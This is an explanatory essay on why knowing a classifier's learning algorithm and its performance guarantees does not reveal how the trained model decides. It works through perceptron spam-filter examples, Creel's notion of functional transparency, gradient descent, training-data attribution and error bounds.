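# Why knowing how a classifier was trained, and what is proved about it, does not tell us how it decides

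## The two algorithms in a learned classifier, and what transparency asks for

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as an email, an X-ray or a loan application, and gives it a label, such as "spam", "tumour" or "low risk". In older software a person wrote the rules for choosing the label, whereas in machine learning a person writes a learning algorithm, which works through examples with known answers and adjusts a set of numbers until the program labels those examples well. The program then uses the final numbers to label new cases.

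Engineers know the learning algorithm in full, since people wrote it, and mathematicians can sometimes prove a limit on how often the resulting classifier will make mistakes. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher Kathleen Creel argued that we can know both and still not know how the trained program gets from an input to a decision. She calls this missing knowledge functional transparency. Whether she is right depends a good deal on what "how" means, which a very small example helps to clarify.

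### A spam filter with three weights

Suppose a spam filter checks only whether an email contains the words "prize", "click" and "meeting". These three properties are its features, the properties of a case that a classifier receives as input. Each feature is 1 if the word occurs and 0 if it does not. The filter multiplies each feature by a weight, a number that sets how much the feature counts, then adds up the results and blocks the email if the total is above zero. A classifier that compares a weighted sum with a threshold in this way is a perceptron, a design that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt published in 1958.

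All three weights start at zero. The learning algorithm runs the filter on example messages, called the training data, each of which comes with the right answer, called its label. If the filter lets a spam message through, the algorithm adds 1 to the weight of every listed word in it. If the filter blocks a legitimate message, the algorithm subtracts 1 from the weight of every listed word in it. If the verdict was right, the algorithm changes nothing. It repeats this until the filter gets through all the examples without a mistake. Here is the first pass through four messages.

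| Words in the message | Label | Total | Verdict | Weights afterwards (prize, click, meeting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prize, click | spam | 0 | let through (wrong) | 1, 1, 0 |
| click, meeting | legitimate | 1 | blocked (wrong) | 1, 0, −1 |
| prize, meeting | legitimate | 0 | let through (right) | 1, 0, −1 |
| click | spam | 0 | let through (wrong) | 1, 1, −1 |

The filter makes no mistakes on the second pass, so training stops. Engineers then estimate how well it will do on new mail by running it on test data, which are labelled messages kept out of training. Suppose one is a colleague's invitation to a meeting about the office prize draw, with a link to click. Its total is 1, and the filter blocks it. No message in the training data had all three words, so this error did not show up during training.

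Real filters have many more features, and many classifiers are neural networks, in which many units like this one are arranged in layers, with the outputs of one layer feeding the next. Training follows the same scheme. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe it as a search through a hypothesis class, the set of all classifiers that the learning algorithm could return. For the toy filter, that means all the filters reachable by adding and subtracting ones. A loss function measures how far the verdicts on the training data are from the labels, and the usual learning algorithms reduce the loss by gradient descent, which shifts the weights a little at a time in a direction that lowers it. Developers choose the type of system, the learning algorithm and the data, as Zednik (2019) points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, but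 they do not normally choose the weights.

### Learner, classifier, function, procedure, code

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes two algorithms, the "learner" and the "classifier". In the toy case, the learner is the procedure of adding and subtracting ones. It doesn't mention prizes or meetings and would work equally well for sorting mushrooms. The classifier is the weighted sum with the weights 1, 1 and −1. After training, someone could delete the learner and the filter would still block mail exactly as before.

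The classifier itself can be divided further into a learned function, a learned procedure and code. The learned function is the complete pairing of inputs with outputs. Here, three words can be present or absent in eight combinations. The filter blocks messages that contain "prize", "click" or both without "meeting", as well as messages that contain all three words, and it lets the other four combinations through. A different procedure can give the same eight verdicts without any arithmetic. It first checks for "meeting". If that word is absent, it blocks the message when at least one of the other words occurs, and if it is present, only when both occur. So the learned function does not determine the learned procedure, which is the series of steps the trained classifier uses to get from input to output. The code is also distinct from the procedure, because a programmer can write either procedure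 in Python or C, with the words in any order.

We can know all of this for the toy filter. It counts the suspicious words, subtracts one if the reassuring word is present, and blocks if the result is above zero. This stops being practical with even modest growth. With fifty words instead of three, the table of the learned function would have more than a thousand trillion lines.

An outsider may also fail to understand a spam filter because the company keeps it secret or because the outsider can't read code. Burrell treats these as two separate kinds of opacity and adds a third that remains when neither applies, a mismatch between optimization over very many dimensions and reasoning on a human scale. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses missing skills, but neither does much about the mismatch. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) cites a similar distinction by the computer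 scientist Cynthia Rudin, between models that are black boxes to everyone because they are complex and models, such as the risk-scoring program COMPAS, that are black boxes only to people without proprietary access. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) lists eight sources, and separates intentional concealment and missing skills from complexity. Creel sets aside concealment and lack of expertise at the start. She studies the opacity that troubles skilled people with full access to the system, and from here on "opacity" means only that.

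### Three things one might know about a program

Creel divides transparency into three forms. One of them, functional transparency, is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level, logical rules by which it turns an input into an output. Her example of its absence is genetic programming. A person writes a loop that assembles programs from small pieces of code, runs them on a task, keeps the best, swaps and mutates their parts, and repeats. After many rounds, the best program may be long and unintuitive, and people may know what class of algorithm it belongs to without knowing which algorithm it is.

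Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realizes the algorithm. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. They found coding errors, and getting the packages to agree took further checks on details such as the accuracy of numerical integration. Cosmologists who had used the packages without knowing of the integration errors knew which calculation they wanted, but not everything about how the code carried it out.

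Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware and data. For example, balloon-borne telescopes that measure the cosmic microwave background fly high enough for cosmic rays to flip bits in their electronics and corrupt the data. A person could understand the algorithm and the code perfectly and still not know that this had happened.

Creel holds that each form can occur without the others, and the last two examples partly show this. One algorithm can be written in code in many ways, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing the code. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, similarly observes that in computer models generally, different sets of computational elements can perform the same higher-level operation. The reverse claim, that someone can know every step the code takes without knowing the algorithm, is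 more contentious.

### Why a full trace is not yet the rule

The view that a full trace would be enough comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition of opacity is the starting point for most of this literature. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys 2008) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. In a 2004 book, Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step.

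Creel has several replies. Speed is irrelevant, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, and we can read its steps in the logs afterwards. Length is a more serious obstacle, because checking every step of a large program could take longer than a human life. A trace also covers only one input. Some programs have one path that anybody could follow, such as one that leads straight to an error message, but nobody would call the whole program transparent for that reason.

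Her main reply would stand even if people had unlimited patience. Someone who had checked every step might still not understand how the steps interact to produce the result, or how much each contributed. For example, a large neural network might perform several million multiplications to block one email. A reader could verify each one with school arithmetic and still be unable to say whether the network blocked the email because of its link, its sender or its spelling.

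The best statement of this point is in Humphreys' own article, which quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The output would be "a mountain of computer tape", and Weinberg asks how anyone would recognize turbulence or temperature in it. Humphreys and Creel may therefore disagree less than her criticism suggests. His definition requires knowledge of the relevant elements but leaves open what those are. Zednik counts an element as relevant if a person can cite it to explain the output, and adds that for many people individual weights are the wrong sort of element. If higher-level patterns can be relevant elements, a trace fails Humphreys' definition too. Beisbart (2026), in *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?*, takes the middle position that Humphreys' kind of opacity affects some machine learning but is only part of what researchers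 complain about. They also complain that they lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

Saying that a neural network's algorithm is its forward pass, the layer-by-layer calculation from input to output, does not tell us what procedure it learned, because this is true of every such network, whatever it has learned. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) calls such descriptions trivial because they leave out what the numbers inside the network represent and what implicit algorithm the forward pass carries out.

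### The argument

Creel's central passage begins with the perceptron, for which there are formal guarantees about performance and about what it can learn. She notes that such results rarely apply to the deep neural networks (networks with many layers) in scientific and industrial use, and then turns to what an observer of a deep network would know. Set out in steps, the reasoning is roughly this:

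1. With the input and the weights in hand, an observer of a network that is not too large can trace every unit's response and so predict the classification.
2. The observer also knows how the learning algorithm works, and knows whatever guarantees there are about its performance.
3. In all but the smallest networks, and without further analysis, the observer still cannot say why the network classified an image successfully, how much each unit contributed, or why another network might classify differently.
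4. Someone who cannot say these things does not know how the learned "algorithm" brings about the classification.
5. Functional transparency requires knowing the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
6. Therefore the observer lacks functional transparency.

The quotation marks around "algorithm" in step 4 are Creel's, and they are prudent, since nobody has shown that a trained network must contain an algorithm in the textbook sense. The words "without further analysis" in step 3 limit the conclusion to what knowledge of the weights, the learning algorithm and the guarantees provides by itself. Further study of the network might still reveal the rules.

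The argument seems weakest at step 3. Step 4 is a linking premise that Creel does not state, but it seems hard to reject, and the argument depends more on step 3. Creel argues at length that tracing does not yield understanding, but she puts the claim that the learning algorithm and the guarantees do not yield it either into a single "although" clause, as something the reader will grant.

Her example does not quite separate having guarantees from being easy to understand. The simple perceptron has guarantees and can be easy to understand, while the deep network mostly lacks guarantees and is hard to understand, so a reader could conclude that the two go together. A perceptron with fifty thousand words instead of three is a better test case, because theorems of the same kind cover it but no one can take it in. Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that linear models,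 rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that large ones can be less transparent than a compact neural network. The three-word filter was transparent because a person could read its three weights, not because of any theorem about it.

A defender of the large perceptron will answer that we already know its rule, which is to add up the weights of the words that occur. Each weight even seems to have a meaning, as the strength of the link between a word and spam. Lipton warns against relying on such meanings because the weights can be fragile. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or weak immunity. Still, the defender's reply shows a gap in Creel's account, which does not specify how high-level a rule must be before knowing it counts as functional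 transparency. "Add up the weights" is a rule, but it is the same for every perceptron, much as the forward pass is for neural networks. The argument works best if it requires a rule that distinguishes this classifier from others of its type and that a person could use to predict its verdicts.

A second weakness in Creel's account concerns structural transparency. She allows that, at least for smaller networks, we know in a sense how the code instantiates the algorithm. But if structural transparency means knowing how code realizes a particular algorithm, one can hardly have it without knowing which algorithm that is. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) applies her scheme more strictly and finds both functional and structural transparency missing, because neither the high-level rules nor the way the weights implement them is known. Creel also defines structural transparency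 more loosely, as an understanding of how the code brings about the program's result. This definition avoids the problem, but it is doubtful that anyone has such an understanding of a deep network either. Her conclusion about functional transparency holds on both definitions.

### Transparency of which algorithm?

Creel concedes in a footnote that a machine-learning system contains at least two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that is learned, and she lets functional transparency refer to both. Taken literally, this usage makes step 6 ambiguous, because the observer in step 2 knows how the learning algorithm works and so has functional transparency of that algorithm but not of the learned one. The conclusion has to be that the observer lacks functional transparency of the learned algorithm. Creel invites readers to add such subdivisions where they help, and this argument needs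 one.

The first level already had a name. Lipton distinguishes three notions of transparency. Simulatability belongs to the model as a whole: a person can take the input and the weights and work through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability belongs to the parts: each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency belongs to the learning algorithm, and it includes guarantees. For linear models, Lipton notes, we can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on datasets nobody has seen yet. (Confusingly, *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* uses "algorithmic" transparency for Creel's first form and means the learned rules by it.)

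We can understand a classifier's learning algorithm without understanding the procedure it learns, and vice versa. A linear model with fifty thousand features can have a learning algorithm that provably converges and a learned procedure that nobody can take in as a whole. Genetic programming might, by luck, produce a four-line program that anyone could read without understanding why the search arrived at it.

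Lipton also denies that modern deep learning has algorithmic transparency, which is compatible with Creel's remark that we know how the learning algorithm works. People know each step of gradient descent because they wrote it down, but Lipton argues that they don't understand why it succeeds on neural networks and can't guarantee in advance that it will succeed on a new problem. Stein and Raidl call this gap learning opacity, a lack of understanding of how the weights develop during training, and they stress that it persists for designers with full access to the process. Step 2 of the argument is therefore defensible only if "knows how the learning algorithm works" means knowing its steps.

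Later authors have built the division between the two levels into their vocabulary.

| Author | Concerning the learning | Concerning the trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | algorithmic transparency | simulatability, decomposability |
| Creel | functional transparency | functional transparency |
| Boge | how-opacity | what-opacity |
| Søgaard | training-opacity | inference-opacity |
| Stein and Raidl | learning opacity | prediction opacity |

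The terms in each column are related but not synonymous. The philosopher Florian Boge's how-opacity concerns the way a network changes its function in response to data, so it belongs with the learning. Greif, however, describes it as a lack of insight into how the model operates, which would move it to the other column. Boge's what-opacity concerns what the network has learned from the data, and Stein and Raidl's prediction opacity similarly concerns which real-world patterns the learned function encodes. Knowing that a filter relies on links and sender addresses would reduce both of these, but one might still not know the steps by which the filter combines them. Anders Søgaard's two terms are closer to the present question. A network is training-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, how its weights resulted from its training data, and inference-opaque if they cannot say why, in general,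 it returns the output it does for a given input. After step 3, Creel's observer still faces something very close to inference-opacity.

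## What knowing the training algorithm tells us

Creel assumes that someone can know how a learning algorithm works without knowing how the resulting classifier decides. We can check this claim by hand for the perceptron, because the whole algorithm is only a few lines long and a theorem bounds the number of mistakes it can make.

The features of a case are a list of numbers x, the weights are a list w, and the label y is +1 or −1. The score w·x is the same weighted sum as in the spam filter. The verdict is + if the score is positive and − if it is negative, so y(w·x) is positive exactly when the verdict is right. The training rule is also the same as the spam filter's, except that a score of zero always counts as a mistake.

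1. Set every weight to zero.
2. Take the next training case and work out y(w·x).
3. If the result is zero or negative, add y·x to w. Otherwise leave w alone.
4. Keep going through the cases until a whole pass brings no change.

Step 3 always improves the score of the current case, but it may worsen the score of another, so training can take several passes.

### A limit on the number of mistakes

Correcting one case can spoil another, but in 1962 the mathematician Albert Novikoff proved that this cannot go on forever if the data are separable, meaning that some fixed set of weights v gives every training case the right label. Let R be the length of the longest x, which is the square root of the sum of its squared features. Let γ, the margin, be the distance from the boundary defined by v to the nearest training case. The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of the order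 of the cases or how often they are repeated.

Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2013), in *Perceptron Mistake Bounds*, give a short proof that compares how far w must reach in the direction of v with how long it can become. Suppose the algorithm has made M mistakes. Each time, it added y·x to w, and each y·x reaches at least γ in the direction of v, so w reaches at least Mγ in that direction. Each mistake also changed the squared length of w by 2y(w·x) plus the squared length of x. The first term was zero or negative because the algorithm had made a mistake on x, and the second is at most R². So the squared length of w is at most MR², and its length is at most √M·R. Since w cannot reach further in any direction than its own length, Mγ ≤ √M·R, and therefore M ≤ (R/γ)².

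As the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out, this limit does not include the number of features. It applies to a filter with fifty thousand words as well as to one with three, although it is weak when the margin is small. It also guarantees that training on separable data ends, because an algorithm that can make only finitely many mistakes must eventually complete a pass without one. Real data are often not separable, and for those Mohri and Rostamizadeh give looser limits that depend on how badly the best available weights do. Mistake limits are also a starting point for deriving bounds on the error for new cases, which are a different kind of result.

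For the filter with the words "prize", "click" and "meeting", R² is 2 and the largest possible γ² is 1/5, so the limit is ten mistakes. The filter made three, but it counted a total of exactly zero as correct for legitimate mail. Trained on the same four messages under the stricter rule, it makes four mistakes and ends with the weights 0, 1 and −2 instead of 1, 1 and −1. The new filter gives "prize" no weight and lets through the colleague's invitation to the office prize draw, which the old filter blocked. Both runs stay well within the limit, so we cannot learn from the theorem that the two filters differ.

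### The same cases in a different order

This can happen even when the algorithm stays the same. For example, suppose there are two training cases with two features each, (3, 1) labeled + and (−1, −3) labeled −. Each trained classifier is then given a new case, (1, −2).

| | (3, 1) comes first | (−1, −3) comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Weights after the first case | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| y(w·x) for the other case | 6, so no change | 6, so no change |
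| Mistakes in training | 1 | 1 |
| Score of the new case | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 6 = −5 |
| Verdict | + | − |

The longest x has R² = 10. The boundary with the widest margin has weights (1, 1) and γ² = 8. The theorem therefore limits the number of mistakes to 10/8, which means one, since the number must be whole. A perceptron that starts at zero must also make at least one mistake, so the theorem gives the exact number for both runs. Yet the two trained classifiers give the new case opposite labels. Their boundaries cross at an angle of about 53 degrees, so they disagree about almost 30% of the directions in which a new case could lie.

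The learning algorithm tells us that neither feature can get a negative weight, because any weights it can produce from the two cases are sums of copies of (3, 1) and (1, 3). So we know before any training that the 1 in the new case will count towards + and the −2 towards −. We don't know which will outweigh the other, and the verdict depends on that. If we also know the order of the cases, we can work out the verdict, but we do so by carrying out the training ourselves and looking at the weights. With two cases and two features, this takes a minute and the weights are easy to read, but a neural network takes much longer to train and its weights are hard to interpret.

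### Gradient descent

In a network with several layers, a wrong verdict does not show which of the many weights ought to change. Gradient descent answers this with calculus. For each weight, the algorithm calculates how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. The list of these rates is the gradient. Each weight then takes a step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × rate for that weight

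The learning rate is a small number that the developer chooses. A minimal example is a "network" that multiplies its input by a weight a and the result by a weight b. Its only training case has the input 1 and the desired output 1, and the loss is the squared error (ab − 1)². The rate for a is 2(ab − 1)b, and the rate for b is 2(ab − 1)a. Suppose a starts at 2, b starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The first step leaves a unchanged, because its rate contains b, which is zero, and raises b to 0.4. The second step changes both weights, a to 2.016 and b to 0.48. If both had started at zero, neither would ever have changed, which is one reason developers give networks random starting weights.

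Any pair of weights whose product is 1 fits this training case perfectly, and the starting point determines which pair training reaches. If the steps are very small, a² − b² keeps its initial value of 4, and combining this with ab = 1 lets us calculate before training that a ≈ 2.06 and b ≈ 0.49. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe such conserved quantities for linear networks, which only multiply and add, and related ones for some other networks. But they call a theory that would track the individual weights of practical systems "all but hopeless". The data, its order, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate still determine the result in those systems, but people find out what it is by running the training.

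Burrell trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, and when she repeated the training, the hidden units (those between input and output) ended up with different weights. This alone doesn't show that the two networks classify digits differently, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, tested the sensitivity with more control. They trained a network up to a chosen moment, copied it, altered the copy slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with all other randomness also fixed. They then blended the two networks' weights in varying proportions and measured the loss of each mixture. If the loss rises along the way, the two networks lie in separate valleys of the loss. Altering a single weight reliably caused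 this separation early in training but not later. The researchers also measured the rise after matching up the hidden units, to allow for the kind of swap just described. Making the networks wider or shallower, or raising the learning rate more gradually at the start, reduced the instability but did not remove it. Networks already trained on another task were more stable by orders of magnitude. Separate valleys show that the same code and data can lead to more than one solution, but not that the solutions give different verdicts, which has to be measured directly.

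Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to three properties of this process. The first is feedback. As in the example with a and b, the step of each weight depends on the current values of the others and changes the conditions for their next steps. The second is sensitivity to the probability distribution from which developers draw the starting weights. They cite an experiment by Kaiming He and colleagues in which a network learned its task under one distribution but not under another that differed in a single parameter. In a study by Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio, the choice of distribution made a difference of up to 12% in test error. The third is sensitivity to the training data and their order. When Bengio and other colleagues trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, its performance on new images depended on whether it was first trained on squares, circles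 and equilateral triangles, and for how long.

Stein and Raidl say that the exact starting values matter less than the strategy. That may be true of how fast a network learns and how well it performs in the end, which their examples measure. But experiments by Kwok and colleagues suggest that a single starting value can affect which solution training reaches.

None of this comes from missing information. Stein and Raidl point out that machine-learning researchers have the exact equations and the exact starting state, whereas meteorologists have only an approximate model of the weather and imprecise measurements. But machine-learning researchers lack a practical grasp of the process, by which Stein and Raidl mean the ability to foresee roughly what a choice will lead to, without calculating it, and to steer training accordingly.

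### The case for understanding the code instead

Perhaps we should look for understanding in how a network is trained rather than in the trained network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than a hundred lines of code define a network that can learn to recognize objects. Researchers understand these lines, teach them to students, and adapt them to new problems. Lillicrap and Kording propose that this is the best understanding of neural networks we have for now, and that neuroscientists should likewise study how brains develop and learn before trying to describe what brains have learned.

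Lillicrap and Kording's main argument is about how far what a network learns can be compressed. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, despite a long tradition of instructional books. Image recognition looks more like Go. At the time of their article, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the compressed versions were no easier for people to understand. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is full of particulars that follow from no general principle. A balloon, for example, may be made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold one. If understanding requires a compact description, and what the network has learned has none, then we can understand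 only the code used to train it.

For many purposes they are right. An engineer who wants to build a better image classifier, or a similar one for birdsong, learns more from the code than from ten million weights. But early in the article they concede that nobody can say how such a network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations. That includes people who understand the training code as well as anyone does, so understanding the code does not supply the knowledge that Creel finds missing. The compression argument explains why. On their account, most of the information in a working network comes from the data, and the code can be short because it leaves that information out. We therefore can't tell from those hundred lines which ears, whiskers or backgrounds a cat classifier will rely on.

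The argument also raises a more serious challenge, which is that functional transparency may be impossible for such networks and therefore unreasonable to demand. But incompressible content does not rule out a simple procedure. A telephone directory hardly compresses at all, yet anyone can explain how to find a name in the alphabetical list and read off the number. A network might combine many learned particulars in an equally orderly way, or it might not, and we can't tell which by counting its weights. A description can also leave out a lot and still answer a particular question, such as whether a filter blocked an email because of its link. Lillicrap and Kording accept that such incomplete descriptions could be useful for prediction. They doubt only that a compact description could do everything the system does, and they leave open whether people will one day understand a network trained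 on ImageNet.

### Where theory predicts the outcome

In some cases we can know what training will find without running it. The simplest are convex problems, where a graph of the loss against the weights is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl has a single lowest point, gradient descent with small enough steps ends up there wherever it starts. With more weights than training cases, the bottom of the bowl may be flat, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well. Even then, for squared error, gradient descent starting from zero goes to the solution whose weights have the smallest sum of squares.

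Separable data also allow infinitely many solutions, as the two perceptrons showed. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which of them gradient descent approaches with the logistic loss. This loss puts a penalty on every case, including those with the right verdict, and the penalty shrinks roughly exponentially as y(w·x) grows. Once all the verdicts are right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Their direction converges, however, and the verdicts depend only on that direction. As the weights grow, the penalties for cases far from the boundary become negligible beside those for the nearest ones, so the nearest cases increasingly determine the direction. It tends towards that of the separator with the widest margin, although the algorithm contains no explicit instruction to maximise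 the margin. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this with the smallest-weights result for squared error, since in both cases the algorithm selects one of infinitely many solutions that make no training errors.

For the two training cases above, the widest-margin direction is (1, 1). The new case (1, −2) then scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the verdict is −. The order of the cases no longer matters, because this version of gradient descent uses both at every step. The starting weights don't matter in the long run either, nor does the step size if it is small enough, as *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) also stresses. So knowing a learning algorithm can help us predict what it will learn. Here, anyone who also knows the data can predict the verdict before training begins.

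Training can take a very long time to approach the widest-margin direction, however, because the distance to it shrinks only about as fast as one over the logarithm of the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues emphasize that a different training method, such as the popular optimizer Adam, changes which solution training favours. The theorem extends to some networks with several layers, including linear ones, but not to deep networks in general.

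Simon and colleagues want to go much further, arguing that a general theory of training is emerging, which they call learning mechanics after the branch of physics. They note that researchers can inspect every ingredient of training and record every weight at every moment, and conclude that the main obstacle is "not opacity, but complexity". By "opacity" they evidently mean concealment, which is not how Creel uses the word.

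Some of the evidence comes from networks simple enough to solve mathematically. If a network stays close to its starting weights throughout training, a linear approximation around those weights describes it well. Training with squared error then leads to a known formula, kernel regression, which predicts the output for a new case by combining the training labels according to how similar the new case is to each training case. The network's design and starting weights determine how similarity is measured. Extremely wide networks behave this way with one particular scaling of their starting weights. But the patterns their hidden units respond to then barely change during training, whereas much of the success of practical networks comes from learning new patterns.

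For realistic networks, the theory mostly consists of regularities in bulk quantities. The loss falls as a predictable power of the amount of data, the size of the network and the computing power. Towards the end of training, a classifier's last hidden layer responds in nearly the same way to all training images of one class, and the average responses for the different classes are evenly spaced. These findings are substantial, but they hold both for a network that sorts X-rays and for one that sorts mushrooms, so they don't explain how the two networks differ. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to be "too low-level" for questions about meaning. For those they look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's learned procedure from its weights and internal activity. They also invite readers to write down a function that tells dogs from cats by their pixel values,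 and remark that people invented deep learning because this is so difficult.

### Tracing one decision to the training data

Suppose someone trains a filter with a weight for each of fifty thousand words by gradient descent for long enough, on separable data, and it blocks an email. The theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that any other long enough run on the same messages would also have blocked it, whatever the starting weights, unless the email lay almost exactly on the boundary. The theorem identifies the classifier as the widest-margin separator of these data, but that description does not tell the sender whether the filter reacted to the link or to the word "prize". To find out, someone has to compute the widest-margin weights for these messages, by training or by some other method, and then read them.

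The proof does offer another way to explain the verdict. The widest-margin weights are a weighted sum of the training cases nearest to the boundary, so the score of any new case splits into one contribution from each of them. In the worked example, both training cases are equally near. When the weights are scaled so that y(w·x) = 1 for both cases, they are (1/4, 1/4), which is 1/16 of (3, 1) minus 1/16 of (−1, −3). We measure how similar the new case (1, −2) is to a training case by multiplying their features pairwise and adding the products. Its similarity is 1 to the positive case (3, 1) and 5 to the negative case (−1, −3), so its score is 1/16 − 5/16 = −1/4. The classifier labels the new case negative because, on this measure, it is five times as similar to the negative case as to the positive one.

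Training-data attribution aims at something similar for networks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) defines it as estimating how a model's output would change if a training example were removed or given more or less weight. Some methods retrain the model many times on random subsets of the data and compare the results. Others, called influence functions, estimate the change mathematically from the finished model. A third group tracks the model over the course of training.

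The influence of a training case also depends on the training run. In the run that began with (3, 1), removing that case changes the weights to (1, 3) and flips the + verdict, whereas removing (−1, −3) changes nothing. In the run with the opposite order, the influences are reversed. So it makes little sense to ask how much a training case influences "the" classifier for these data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) makes the same observation about networks, where the starting weights and the order of the data lead to different solutions, and treats these sources of chance as a random variable in its definitions. *MAGIC* (2025), by Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom, instead estimates how one specific model would have behaved with different training data. By calculating influence through the whole training process, the method predicts the effect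 of removing data almost perfectly. It takes a lot of computation, since it needs a separate run for every prediction one wants to explain. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation by estimating many influences from a small number of such runs.

Even exact influences can mislead. If the training data contained (3, 1) twice, removing either copy alone would change nothing, so each would have an influence of zero, even though together they decided the verdict. Such redundancy is common in the text used to train language models, and *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* finds that it makes attribution methods perform worse.

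Suppose these difficulties were solved, and an exact method traced the blocked email to forty spam messages from last March. That would partly explain how the filter came to block the email, and would be especially useful if someone had mislabelled the messages. But they contain links, senders, phrases and spelling mistakes, and the list doesn't show which of these the filter learned from. A person can look for what the messages have in common with the new email, but will be using a human idea of resemblance. In the worked example we could see the classifier's own measure of resemblance, because it only multiplied and added the features. In a deep network, that measure depends on what the hidden units have learned to respond to, which is part of what we wanted to find out. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang in which changing one training image, too slightly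 for anyone to see, reversed a network's classifications on 16 of 30 test images. An attribution method could correctly identify the altered image as the cause, but a person looking at it couldn't see what had made the difference.

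## What performance guarantees say about a classifier

The perceptron theorem bounds the number of mistakes made during training, but people who rely on a classifier care about its mistakes on new cases. Several kinds of theorem bound those, using facts about the classifier that range from its test score to its weights and internal activity. How much we can learn about the classifier from a guarantee depends on which facts the guarantee uses.

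### A test on held-out cases

A classifier's true error is the probability that it mislabels a random case from the source it will be used on. Nobody can measure this directly, because the source keeps supplying new cases. Engineers instead measure the test error, the share of n held-out cases that the classifier mislabels. If these cases come independently from the same source, each one is like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error.

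A bad classifier may be lucky in the test. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits how often this happens. The probability that the test error is more than ε below the true error is at most e^(−2nε²). Let δ be the risk of being misled that the engineers will accept. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ test error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

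Suppose a spam filter makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 test emails, so its test error is 5%, and the engineers accept a risk of δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 1/0.05 is about 3.0, so the added term is √(3.0/20,000), or about 0.012. The true error is therefore at most about 6.2%, with 95% confidence. An exact calculation for coin tosses lowers this limit to about 5.4%. The 95% means that if many engineers each tested the filter on a fresh random sample of emails, no more than about one in twenty would calculate a limit below the filter's true error.

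The calculation requires only the number of test cases, the number of wrong verdicts, and the assurance that the engineers finalized the filter before testing it, so it can be done without knowing how the filter reaches its verdicts.

### Bounds from the training data

The training error can't simply replace the test error, because the learning algorithm picked this classifier for doing well on the training data. If a thousand fair coins are tossed ten times each, at least one will probably land on heads every time, even though it is fair. Likewise, a large hypothesis class H may contain bad classifiers that happen to fit the training data.

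The remedy is to make the inequality hold for every classifier in H at once. If H contains |H| classifiers, we allow each of them a risk of only δ/|H|, so that the risks add up to at most δ. Replacing δ by δ/|H| in the formula gives the finite-class bound:

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The spam filter with three words sorts eight kinds of message into two groups, so it could learn any of 2⁸ = 256 functions, and ln 256 is about 5.5. With 10,000 training messages, the added term would be about 0.02. The filter was trained on four messages, which makes the term 1.03, so the theorem limits the error to 103%, a vacuous bound because it rules out no possible error rate.

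If every classifier in H can be described in 1,000 bits, H contains at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ classifiers, and ln|H| is at most about 693. With 10,000 training cases, the added term is then about 0.19. With descriptions of a million bits, it is about 5.9, and the bound is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The term reaches 1 at around 29,000 bits, or less than four kilobytes. ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 11.7 million weights, takes up more than 370 million bits at 32 bits per weight.

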